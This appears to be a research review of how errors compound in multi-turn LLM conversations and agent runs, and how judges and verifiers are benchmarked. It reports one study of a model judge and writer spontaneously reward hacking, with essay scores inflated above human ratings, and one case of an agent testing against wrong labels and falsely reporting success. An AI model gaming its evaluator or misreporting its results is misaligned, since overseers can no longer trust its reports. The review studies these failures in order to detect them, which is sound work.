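The model's own mistakes also persisted. Irrelevant text before each message was enough to make the count go wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers used, 5,072 of the 8,000 answers then contained a wrong count.

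In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined whether old mistakes also cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To count only new mistakes, they marked a turn correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

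All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length matters. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

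The long-run error rate depends on how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. Suppose the chance of a new mistake is a + bm, where a is the error rate with a clean history, m is the share of mistakes among the answers so far, and b is the strength of their effect. If b is below 1, the error rate eventually settles at a/(1 − b). With a = 2% and b = 0.5, it levels off at about 4% by turn 100. With b = 0.9, it is about 9% at turn 100 and slowly approaches 20%. A test of only a few turns would hardly distinguish these cases.

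### When reasoning helps

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but Sinha and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before each answer removed it, so planted errors did not affect recent "thinking" models. Reasoning also let models do more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 2,100.

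Reasoning may help more on this task than on most, because the dictionary is always in the model's input and the model can check any step against it. In the invented conversation, the report contains no founding date, so the model could not derive the year 2009 from it by reasoning. Reasoning could still reveal that the date is missing, but only if the model goes back to the report instead of starting from its own summary.

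### Models keep to their earlier replies

A user can sometimes supply information that a model lacks, but the model may not use it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user either gave the conditions of a problem a few at a time or gave some wrong ones and then corrected them. In one example, a model first suggests hailing a ride. When the user's budget changes, the model keeps to that plan and suggests looking for a carpool, although the user is in a hurry. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this tendency contextual inertia.

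When asked to find what caused each of the wrong final answers, GPT-4o traced 70–90% of them to the model's earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn.

That figure probably overstates the usual effect of false statements. The study included only problems the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once, which leaves out many problems where new mistakes are likely. The 70–90% also includes earlier replies that seemed correct when the model wrote them but misled it once the user added more information. GPT-4o may have misclassified some cases too.

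GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the previous reply. Most followed it closely, and incorrect answers did so about as closely as correct ones. Consistency with earlier replies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, and an evaluator that rewards consistency may favor answers that repeat an earlier mistake.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models no new information and asked for an answer after a wrong one had appeared in the conversation. The wrong answer came either from the user, as a suggestion, or from the model's own earlier replies, and nobody corrected it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on questions about geometric shapes and 40% worse on programming problems. The programming test used problems the model had failed on its first attempt, so the drop may be smaller on easier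 ones.

The planted answers did not have to be convincing to hurt performance. For geometry problems that a model normally solved every time, Nam and colleagues planted a random whole number between 0 and 100 as the answer. In tests on small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% when the same mistake appeared five times instead of once.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning in these tests. The 38% and 40% figures combine all three models, so they don't show how much Gemini's reasoning protected it. They are still a reason to be cautious about extending Sinha and colleagues' result to harder questions.

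A wrong answer in the history also reduces how often selection can yield a correct answer. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being correct, at least one of four independent candidates will be correct 59% of the time. If a wrong answer in the history cut each candidate's chance by 40%, to 12%, that figure would fall to 40%.

Coverage could fall further because the candidates also become more alike. Nam and colleagues found that models tended to repeat a solution from the history, even when that solution was correct and others were possible. Drawing more candidates from the same history therefore helps less than it would if the candidates were more varied.

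Training can reduce both problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for final answers to which it would have assigned a high probability if it had received all the information in one message. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the histories used in reinforcement learning. This improved performance after a bad history by 43–60% compared with the same training without the added mistakes.

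### Hallucinations in factual conversations

The experiments so far used tasks with known answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The benchmark has 950 opening questions. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

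Outside programming, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judge extracts individual claims, searches the web and reads the sources, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. In one example, the model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, their answers should not change over time. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and fails the whole response if it finds one.

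Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search, at 38.2%. Without web search, their rates were 60.0% and 53.8%. Both models date from late 2025.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the legal, research and medical conversations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they found that models later repeated between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of the wrong references in their first answers to research questions.

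Exact repetition can therefore explain only a small part of most models' later errors. A false claim can also lead to new false claims with different references, which the count doesn't include. Reasoning had no consistent effect on repetition. GPT-5.2 repeated fewer of its wrong references with reasoning (12.5%), but GPT-5 repeated more (9.4%, versus 5.4% without it).

The questions also changed from turn to turn. The model that wrote the follow-ups was told to be specific, which may have made them harder to answer from memory. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later turns, apparently because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. Fan and colleagues didn't test the same follow-up question after both correct and incorrect histories, which Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals, so it isn't clear how much of the rise in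 hallucinations comes from earlier mistakes.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests models in conversations of up to 100 turns in which the questions get no harder. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when the model received the full history, but held up when it received a verified summary of the current state of the task instead.

The paper also examines possible warning signs that a working system could monitor. Measures of coherence and stability stayed flat or rose as accuracy fell. This would happen if a model adopted a wrong account of the task and then answered consistently with it. However, the paper attributes much of the failure to find a warning sign to how little a single 100-turn conversation can reveal.

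### When a judge's feedback drives revision

In some systems, a judge criticises a single answer instead of choosing among candidates, and the generator revises that answer. The judge's comments also become part of the history. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, and another copy revised it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays.

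They compared the judge's scores with two other sets of scores. Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version, and none of them saw more than one version of the same essay. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version with the same rubric, but without access to the earlier versions or comments.

The judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell at the last revision. Scores from the copy that saw only one version at a time stayed close to the human scores. The copy and the judge were the same model scoring the same essays, so the history must have caused the judge's scores to rise.

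Pan and colleagues then varied how many previous rounds the judge and the writer could see. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The total amount of history therefore doesn't explain the inflation. But each setting used only 23 essays, so the test could have missed a small gap.

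The proposed explanation is that two copies of a model with the same context are likely to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the judge wrongly considers improvements. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores also rose in the later revisions. At about the same time, Xu and colleagues found that models' scores for their own output became more inflated over repeated revisions. They measured true quality mostly by comparison with reference texts, not by human ratings.

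When TMAX-9B both proposes and chooses commands in Mid-Harness, the two roles also share a history. Pan and colleagues found inflated scores in a similar setting, although they used essays, which lack the check that a command's result provides.

### Chains of several models

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors decreased, by their main measure, as text passed from one model to the next. Errors would be expected to grow if later models only built on earlier answers. The researchers built 500 chains from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, covering ten fields of knowledge. Each model received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. In chains of three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

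However, factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 in the same chains. The two measures can disagree because the hallucination score isn't the share of claims that are false. One part of it scores each claim as

((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

Here, s is the claim's similarity to the closest fact in a reference collection, ψ is its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and λ is a weight. The final score also includes a language model's assessment.

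Under this formula, a true claim that is missing from the collection can raise the score. A model can therefore lower the score by leaving out such claims or using more standard wording, without correcting any errors. That could explain why the score fell by a third while accuracy did not improve.

The small change in accuracy is still evidence that errors don't grow rapidly over a chain of three models. But each model had to write an updated answer, which gave it a chance to correct earlier claims. An agent in the middle of a task usually has to take the next step instead, and may never return to the earlier claim. Different models in a chain may also be less likely to share a misunderstanding than two copies of one model.

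### Extending the evidence to evaluators

All of these experiments except the essay study measured how a history affects the model that writes the answers. None added a false statement to a history and measured whether an evaluator then approved more wrong candidates. The essay study comes closest, but it measured inflated scores for writing quality, and it used models from 2023.

Extending the results to evaluators requires assuming, among other things, that the evaluator reads and relies on the history. An evaluator that sees only the latest candidate and the original sources cannot pick up a false statement from an earlier turn, but it may lack information it needs.

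Another assumption is that a model treats other models' mistakes much as it treats its own. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the planted errors appeared as the model's own past answers. An evaluator's input often includes the statements it accepted but not its earlier verdicts, so it has no series of bad verdicts to continue. For such an evaluator, the tests in which users suggested wrong answers are more relevant, because those mistakes also came from someone else. But the models in those tests had to produce an answer, and recognising a correct answer among several candidates may be easier.

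It's also unclear how much reasoning would protect an evaluator. Writing out an analysis could help it notice a false premise, but the analysis can also assume the premise is true.

In one part of Serval's experiment, the model had to recognise whether each record had appeared earlier, much as an agent's evaluator may have to decide whether a command repeats earlier work. The model wrongly reported 1 of 3,860 new records as a repeat in the first 200 steps, and 39 of 3,740 in the next 200. The error rate rose from about 0.03% to about 1%, but Serval couldn't separate the effect of the longer history from that of having more records to remember.

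Few studies measure an evaluator's error by turn. Kim and colleagues' interviews covered only three turns, and the falling agreement in Mid-Harness doesn't measure error. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a developer can't assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. The paper names a preregistered test of trajectory length as the next step.

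*RankJudge* (2026) describes a benchmark that could provide some of the missing data. A judge reads two conversations, one with a single flawed reply, and must choose the better conversation and name the round with the flaw. Grouping the judge's mistakes by round would show whether it misses late flaws more often than early ones. But because the flawed conversation has only one flawed reply, the benchmark can't show what happens when later replies build on the flaw.

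*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the errors that judges miss in agents handling real transactions, distinguishes defects within a single turn from those that involve information carried across turns. The false founding date becomes a defect of the second kind after turn 1. The answer about the grant follows correctly from the summary, so a judge can find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the original report.

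In a direct test, an evaluator would judge the same candidates after three histories of equal length: one with an accepted false statement, one with the correct statement in its place, and one with unrelated text. If the evaluator approved more wrong candidates after the history with the false statement than after the other two, the difference would measure the effect of the false statement separately from the effect of length.

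## How is an evaluator tested before it is trusted to guide search?

Developers usually test an evaluator on fixed pairs of answers, one better than the other, and count how often it prefers the better one. This pairwise accuracy is easy to measure because it doesn't require running a search, but it poorly predicts how well a search will work. In a search, the evaluator has to find the best of many similar candidates from one generator, and a single wrong candidate with an inflated score can be chosen over all the better ones.

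### From pairwise accuracy to selection accuracy

Suppose a generator produces five candidates, exactly one of them correct, and the evaluator has a pairwise accuracy of 80%. The evaluator picks the correct candidate only if it scores that candidate above all four wrong ones. The chance of this is probably higher than 0.8⁴, or 41%, because the four comparisons aren't independent. They all involve the same correct candidate, so if its score is high enough to beat one wrong candidate, it will probably beat the others too.

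A better conversion needs an assumption about the scores. Suppose all scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and correct candidates score d points higher than wrong ones on average. The pairwise accuracy is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to d = 1.19. The chance that one correct candidate outscores m − 1 wrong ones is

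∫ Φ(x)^(m−1) · φ(x − d) dx

Here x is the correct candidate's score, φ(x − d) is the probability density of that score, and Φ(x)^(m−1) is the chance that every wrong candidate scores lower. With five candidates, the correct one has a 56% chance of scoring highest.

| Pairwise accuracy | One correct among 5, by multiplying | One correct among 5, normal scores | One correct among 100, normal scores |
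|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 41% | 5% |
| 80% | 41% | 56% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 74% | 26% |

An evaluator that picks the correct output in nine pairs out of ten would still fail about three times in four when it has to find the one correct candidate among 100.

Researchers who study perception use the same kind of calculation. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* includes an example in which the best possible accuracy is 74% with two options, 64% with three and 58% with four. Multiplying 74% by itself once for each option beyond the second would give 55% for three options and 41% for four.

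An evaluator with 80% pairwise accuracy may pick the one correct candidate among five anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on how its errors are spread across tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time if all its errors fall on 20% of tasks, where it ranks all four wrong candidates above the correct one. If it instead ranks exactly one wrong candidate above the correct one on 80% of tasks, it succeeds only 20% of the time. So the 90% accuracy that tree search needed in Chen, White and colleagues' simulation is not a safe threshold for a real evaluator, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

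It is therefore better to measure selection directly. A developer can draw one pool of N candidates for each task, have the evaluator score them all, and estimate the result of best-of-k for every k up to N. *V-STaR* (2024) gives the formula:

best-of-k = Σ_i C(N − i − 1, k − 1) · α_i / C(N, k)

Suppose an evaluator scores five candidates and, from highest score to lowest, they are wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong. A candidate picked at random is correct 40% of the time. Best-of-2, which draws two of the five at random and keeps the one with the higher score, succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate then falls to 40% for best-of-3, 20% for best-of-4, and zero for best-of-5. The evaluator prefers the correct answer in four of the six pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, but larger draws are more likely to include the top-scored candidate, which is wrong.

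Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of the highest-scoring answers that are correct. A test with few candidates may include hardly any of these answers, so it should use at least as many candidates as the search will.

### Easy pairs and similar candidates

RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models and judges, consists of fixed pairs of answers. The two answers in a pair come from different generators, so an evaluator may be able to pick the better one by its style. The best evaluators now exceed 95% accuracy on the test.

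Landesberg shows that easy comparisons can raise an evaluator's test results. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of untied pairs it ranked correctly from 67.6% to 88.2%. However, GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

In a small pilot, Landesberg drew all the answers to each of 24 prompts from one generator, as best-of-n does. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge found the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. In the earlier comparison of five judges on 500 prompts, adjusting the scores to match the reference ratings raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed the choices, because the adjustment kept the answers in the same order.

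Agents' finished trajectories can also be hard for an evaluator to tell apart. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied the scoring method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* to 36 command-line tasks that each had both successful and failed attempts. The median gap between the scores of competing attempts was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 tasks.

Newer benchmarks check whether their rankings of evaluators predict how well those evaluators select outputs in practice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average benchmark scores and their average results in best-of-n selection. Scores on its factuality questions were the best predictor, which suggests that spotting hallucinations is useful in many fields.

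Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results much less accurately when the best answer depends on the user's personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.26 for the new benchmark and 0.09 for two older ones. A general benchmark can help a developer shortlist evaluators, but the final test needs outputs from the developer's own generator on the developer's own tasks.

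### JETTS

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built a benchmark called JETTS that measures how much a judge improves a generator's answers. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generators of similar sizes. The questions came from eight sets covering mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each judge could take part in up to three tasks:

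- **Reranking:** The judge chooses among ten finished answers from the same generator. One is the greedy answer, which the generator writes at temperature zero, and the other nine are random samples.
- **Beam search:** The judge ranks ten partial answers at each step and keeps five, and the generator extends each of those in two ways. This task covers only mathematics and programming.
- **Revision:** The judge criticises an answer and the generator revises it, up to nine times. The judge then chooses among all the versions.

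For reranking and beam search, the score is normalised helpfulness:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_judge is the performance of the answers the judge selects, p_greedy is that of the greedy answers, and p_oracle is that of perfect selection. For example, if the judge's selections are right 64% of the time, greedy answers are right 60% of the time, and perfect selection would be right 80% of the time, then h is 0.2. A negative score means the user would do better to take the greedy answer.

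The revision score is the performance of the revised answers divided by that of the greedy answers or of reranking, whichever is better. A value below 1 means revision was not worth doing.

| Evaluator | Reranking | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | Not possible |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | Not tested | Not possible |
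| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | Not possible |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | Not possible |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 | Not possible |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | Not tested |
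| Process reward model | Not tested | 0.195 | Not possible |

In reranking, the best judge scored 0.177, ahead of the best reward model at 0.113. In beam search, the best judge scored 0.138, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model a tenth of that judge's size, scored 0.195. The judges had no specific training in assessing unfinished answers. Still, judges that did well at reranking also tended to do well at beam search, so Zhou and colleagues recommend the reranking test, which takes less compute, as a substitute for most purposes.

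RewardBench misses much of the difference between small and large judges. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic is only about 4 points less accurate on RewardBench than the 70-billion-parameter version, but in JETTS reranking it produced less than a quarter of the larger model's improvement. Zhou and colleagues think the gap is wider in JETTS partly because all the answers come from one generator, so there are fewer differences in style that a judge can use to identify the better one.

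The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Most judges helped on instruction-following tasks and some helped with mathematics, but none reliably improved programming answers. On the two sets of maths problems whose final answers could be compared automatically, no judge reliably beat a simple majority vote.

The critiques did not improve answers either. On average, revised answers were between 0.4% and 6% worse than the better alternative. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticised the style of correct ones, which sometimes led the generator to change a correct answer to a wrong one. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may write more useful critiques.

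### Finding errors in trajectories and conversations

An evaluator that guides an agent also has to find mistakes inside a long record. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human-labeled steps from 1,000 trajectories by agents that searched for information and used software tools. A step scores +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful.

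The best of 20 evaluators, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly. It correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two models whose errors were examined most closely tended to label too many steps as correct. Accepting a wrong step is the more harmful error for an agent that can't undo its actions.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on research agents. An editor model took a trajectory or report, planted one error and left the rest unchanged, and two people checked the result. A judge then scored the original and the altered version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in tool use and 47.5% for errors in the final report, which shows that judges often miss a single error in a long text.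 Because equal scores counted as failures, the rates below 50% are not worse than guessing.

GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it was shown only the affected step instead of the whole trajectory. In a real task, nobody knows in advance which step to show, so the judge would have to check each one. Judges also did worse when they had to find the original among four to seven altered versions, especially with trajectories.

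For conversations, *RankJudge* counts a judge as correct only if it identifies the better of two conversations, the round with the flaw and the type of flaw. It rates 21 judges and the conversation pairs on one Elo scale, where the gap between a judge's rating and a pair's rating predicts how often the judge will be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 1510. A typical pair with an invented answer has a rating of 849, so Claude Opus 4.7 should judge it correctly about 98% of the time. A typical pair in which the assistant should have asked for clarification has a rating of 1525, which lowers that figure to about 48%. Invented answers were easier to catch because the judge could check them against a source document.

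The model that writes the test conversations can affect the ranking of judges. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it wrote them. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

Some benchmarks test an evaluator's verdicts on whole trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) has evaluators compare pairs of trajectories from agents that use several tools. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) contains 681 cases from eleven fields, and its experiments test whether better verification leads to better choices among stored attempts.

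### Locating where a long run went wrong

Knowing that an agent failed doesn't show which decision caused the failure. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed attempts by web-search agents, averaging 73 messages each. For each attempt, a researcher marked the critical step, the earliest decision that led the agent toward its wrong answer. Correcting that decision would have made the right answer attainable. Because the exact step can be debatable, the researcher also marked a short range of acceptable steps.

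The researchers' own method, SearchAuditor, has a language model write three reports on the record. One covers the record as a whole. Another traces each unsupported condition in the question back to the decision where the agent stopped checking it. The last goes through the decisions in order. The model then reads the reports with the relevant passages, chooses the critical step and its cause, and proposes a correction.

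With GPT-5.5, the method found the exact step in 44.9% of cases and a step within the acceptable range in 58.7%. It got the step, the cause and the correction right in 32.3% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the best existing method. Having the model reread the evidence worked better than taking a vote among the three reports.

Only one researcher labelled each attempt, with suggestions from a language model, so some labels may be wrong. Liang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on these labels. They took 213 failed attempts by the model Kimi-K2.6 on a new set of questions, returned to the step that SearchAuditor had identified, added its correction, and let the agent continue. This fixed 17.4% of the failures, while starting from scratch fixed 9.4%. A general instruction to reconsider, given at the same step, fixed only 5.6%, so finding the step was not enough by itself.

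After the critical step, the agents made 16.7 more tool calls on average without repairing the mistake. Of the critical steps, 45.9% came in the last third of the attempt. This share may overstate how often agents make mistakes late in a task, because they have more time to repair early mistakes and the collection contains only failures. SearchAuditor also has the information that each attempt failed, which an evaluator guiding an agent does not have.

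A conversation can contain several mistakes that together cause a failure. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, study assistants that gradually work out what a user wants. For example, a user who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." may get only earlier flights because the assistant misread the request. When the user rejects a suggestion, their method, Loci, gives each remaining flight x a probability b(x) of being the one the user wants, based on how well it fits everything the assistant recorded. The chance that record i is wrong is then

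c_i = Σ b(x), over every x that record i rules out

One flight may conflict with several records, so several records can score high. The researchers planted errors in the records to test the method. At the highest error rate, the record the method ranked as most likely to be wrong was wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method. The method needs a list of everything the user might want, which an agent on an open-ended task doesn't have.

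### Measuring errors over many turns

To find out whether an evaluator gets worse during a task, a developer has to measure false acceptances and false rejections separately at each turn. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a similar measurement for safety judges on spoken conversations of three to ten turns, comparing how well they detect problems at each turn with how well they do at the first. The differences were large enough to matter in practice and depended on the form in which the judge received the conversation.

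Testing an evaluator on the same candidates after 5, 20 and 40 turns of history is fairer than grouping its errors by turn, as long as all the facts needed for the decision are still available. Grouping by turn is not enough because only the longer tasks reach the late turns, as with Mid-Harness. The HALLUHARD conversations and the interviews by Kim and colleagues don't allow the same candidates to be compared after different amounts of history.

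Some of the histories also have to contain a planted false statement, as in the direct test described earlier. *Time to REFLECT* changes one step and leaves the later ones alone. This method can test whether a judge notices an error, but not how the error spreads, because the later steps come from an agent that never made it. To study how it spreads, the developer has to plant the false statement and let the agent continue from there.

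Testers then need to count inherited and new errors separately. In AgentProcessBench, once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. This rule can help an evaluator choose among finished trajectories. When DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the steps with reasoning enabled, selection among eight attempts succeeded 64.2% of the time with the rule and 50.9% without it. With reasoning disabled, the same model did slightly better without the rule.

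But the rule can make a constant error rate look like a rising one. Suppose an evaluator accepts a new error on 3% of turns and the agent never repairs any. If every later turn depends on the earlier ones, the share of turns counted as wrong rises from 3% at the first turn to 78% at the fiftieth. Each accepted answer therefore needs two labels, one for whether it agrees with the original sources and one for whether it follows from the history. In the earlier grant conversation, the answer that a company founded in 1987 is too old disagrees with the facts but follows from the history, so it is an inherited error.

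Many actions have no obvious label because their value depends on what happens next. If the developer can save and restore the environment's state, they can use Monte Carlo estimation to label actions, as with the steps of a maths answer, but this takes a lot of computation. The developer needs about 135 continuations of each action to separate a 62% chance of success from a 50% chance by two standard errors. With four candidates, that is 540 continuations for a single turn, so in practice the developer has to sample a few turns from each stage of the task.

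The action with the highest estimated value is often ahead partly by luck, which is the winner's curse again. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of the continuations to pick the best action and the other half to estimate its value. The saved states should come from situations that the evaluator's own choices create, as in the training method DAgger.

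## What keeps evaluator errors from accumulating?

Evaluator errors build up over a long task for several reasons, and each remedy addresses only some of them. Backtracking can undo some mistakes, soft or pessimistic selection reduces the influence of an evaluator's overestimates, and distillation can improve a small evaluator. None of these gives the evaluator new evidence about whether the work is correct.

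### Checking the result instead of the record

If an agent tests its work against the wrong labels and reports success, as in the data-merging task, an evaluator that reads only the trajectory may believe the report. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, from November 2026, describes an evaluator that also inspects the files and runs programs in the environment the agent left behind. It works in four stages:

1. **Claims:** A language model splits the trajectory into separate claims and notes which ones depend on others. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence the choice of claims.
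2. **Required checks:** A separate model call turns the task description into a list of conditions that the finished work must meet. This call doesn't see the agent's work, so the agent can't swap the real goal for an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. Another call looks for gaps in the list, where wrong work would pass or correct work would fail.
3. **Evidence:** Further calls choose a test for each condition, run it and review the result. For some conditions the record of commands is enough, but others need evidence from the environment itself.
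4. **Verdict:** An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, which from best to worst are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. A crashed or failed check never counts as a pass. If all the evidence for the final result comes from the trajectory, the program abstains by returning "unverified".

The test used five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so selection mattered only on the other 36, and the highest possible score was 86. The system, using GPT-5.6 Luna as its model, got credit for 80 tasks, including 30 of those 36. A scoring evaluator that used the same model and the tournament from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* got credit for 74, including 24 of the 36.

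The rule for ties may have widened this gap. A task counted as solved if any top-ranked attempt passed, even if a failed attempt tied with it. A user needs one result, and choosing at random between those two attempts would succeed half the time. Ties are more likely with five verdicts than with detailed scores, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. If 12 of the 30 credited tasks had been such two-way ties, random choice would have solved 24 on average, the same as the scoring evaluator.

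The frequency of ties also depends on the tie-break rule, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the attempt that violates fewer optional requirements wins. In the appendix, the attempt with the larger share of verified requirements wins, a rule that would probably leave fewer ties.

The scoring evaluator was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't use the probabilities of GPT-5.6 Luna's score tokens. The best published tournament result on the same attempts, about 78 of 89, used score-token probabilities from another model. Four two-way ties would be enough to cancel the remaining two-task lead.

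In a second experiment, which ties don't affect, the evaluator checked claims while the agent was still working and reported any that failed. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the evaluator and 63 without it. It also solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems, compared with 8 without the evaluator, and 45 of 50 tasks that involved finding security faults in software, compared with 37. However, each agent tried each task only once. The evaluator also made the work take about ten times as long, and the agent without it did not get the same extra computation.

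Running a check doesn't help if the check relies on the agent's mistake. In one task, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth, but its ranking was wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna compared the answer with that ranking and verified the answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model in the same system, limited its verdict to what the record and the file showed, and returned "partial". In another task, both models checked recovered data against a database that the agent had repaired, and both wrongly verified the result.

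Both models also made the opposite error when they rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported a standard Python module that the task description didn't mention. On two of the 36 tasks, the system couldn't run the decisive checks, so it chose among unverified attempts and picked a wrong one each time, which would have been worse for a user than no answer.

Direct checks can find errors that a benchmark misses. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 matrices, the evaluator found one for which an attempt's answer failed the test printed in the task, although the benchmark had given that attempt full marks.

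### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's proof checker offers a much stronger guarantee than a set of tests. Once it accepts a lemma, an agent can use the lemma in thousands of later steps without adding a logical error. But the guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its maximum. A correct Lean version needs the assumption that the set isn't empty and the conclusion that the function's value at one point x is at least as high as at every other point. If a translation reverses the order of the quantifiers, the conclusion becomes that for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high. This is trivially true because x can be y. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a later proof might cite it as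 the real theorem.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that an initially smooth fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, which resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalise the argument in Lean and verify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that the two arguments differ.

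For example, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different method. A bound on the fluid's pressure also has a different form and proof in Lean. The paper's versions may well be correct, but Lean hasn't checked them.

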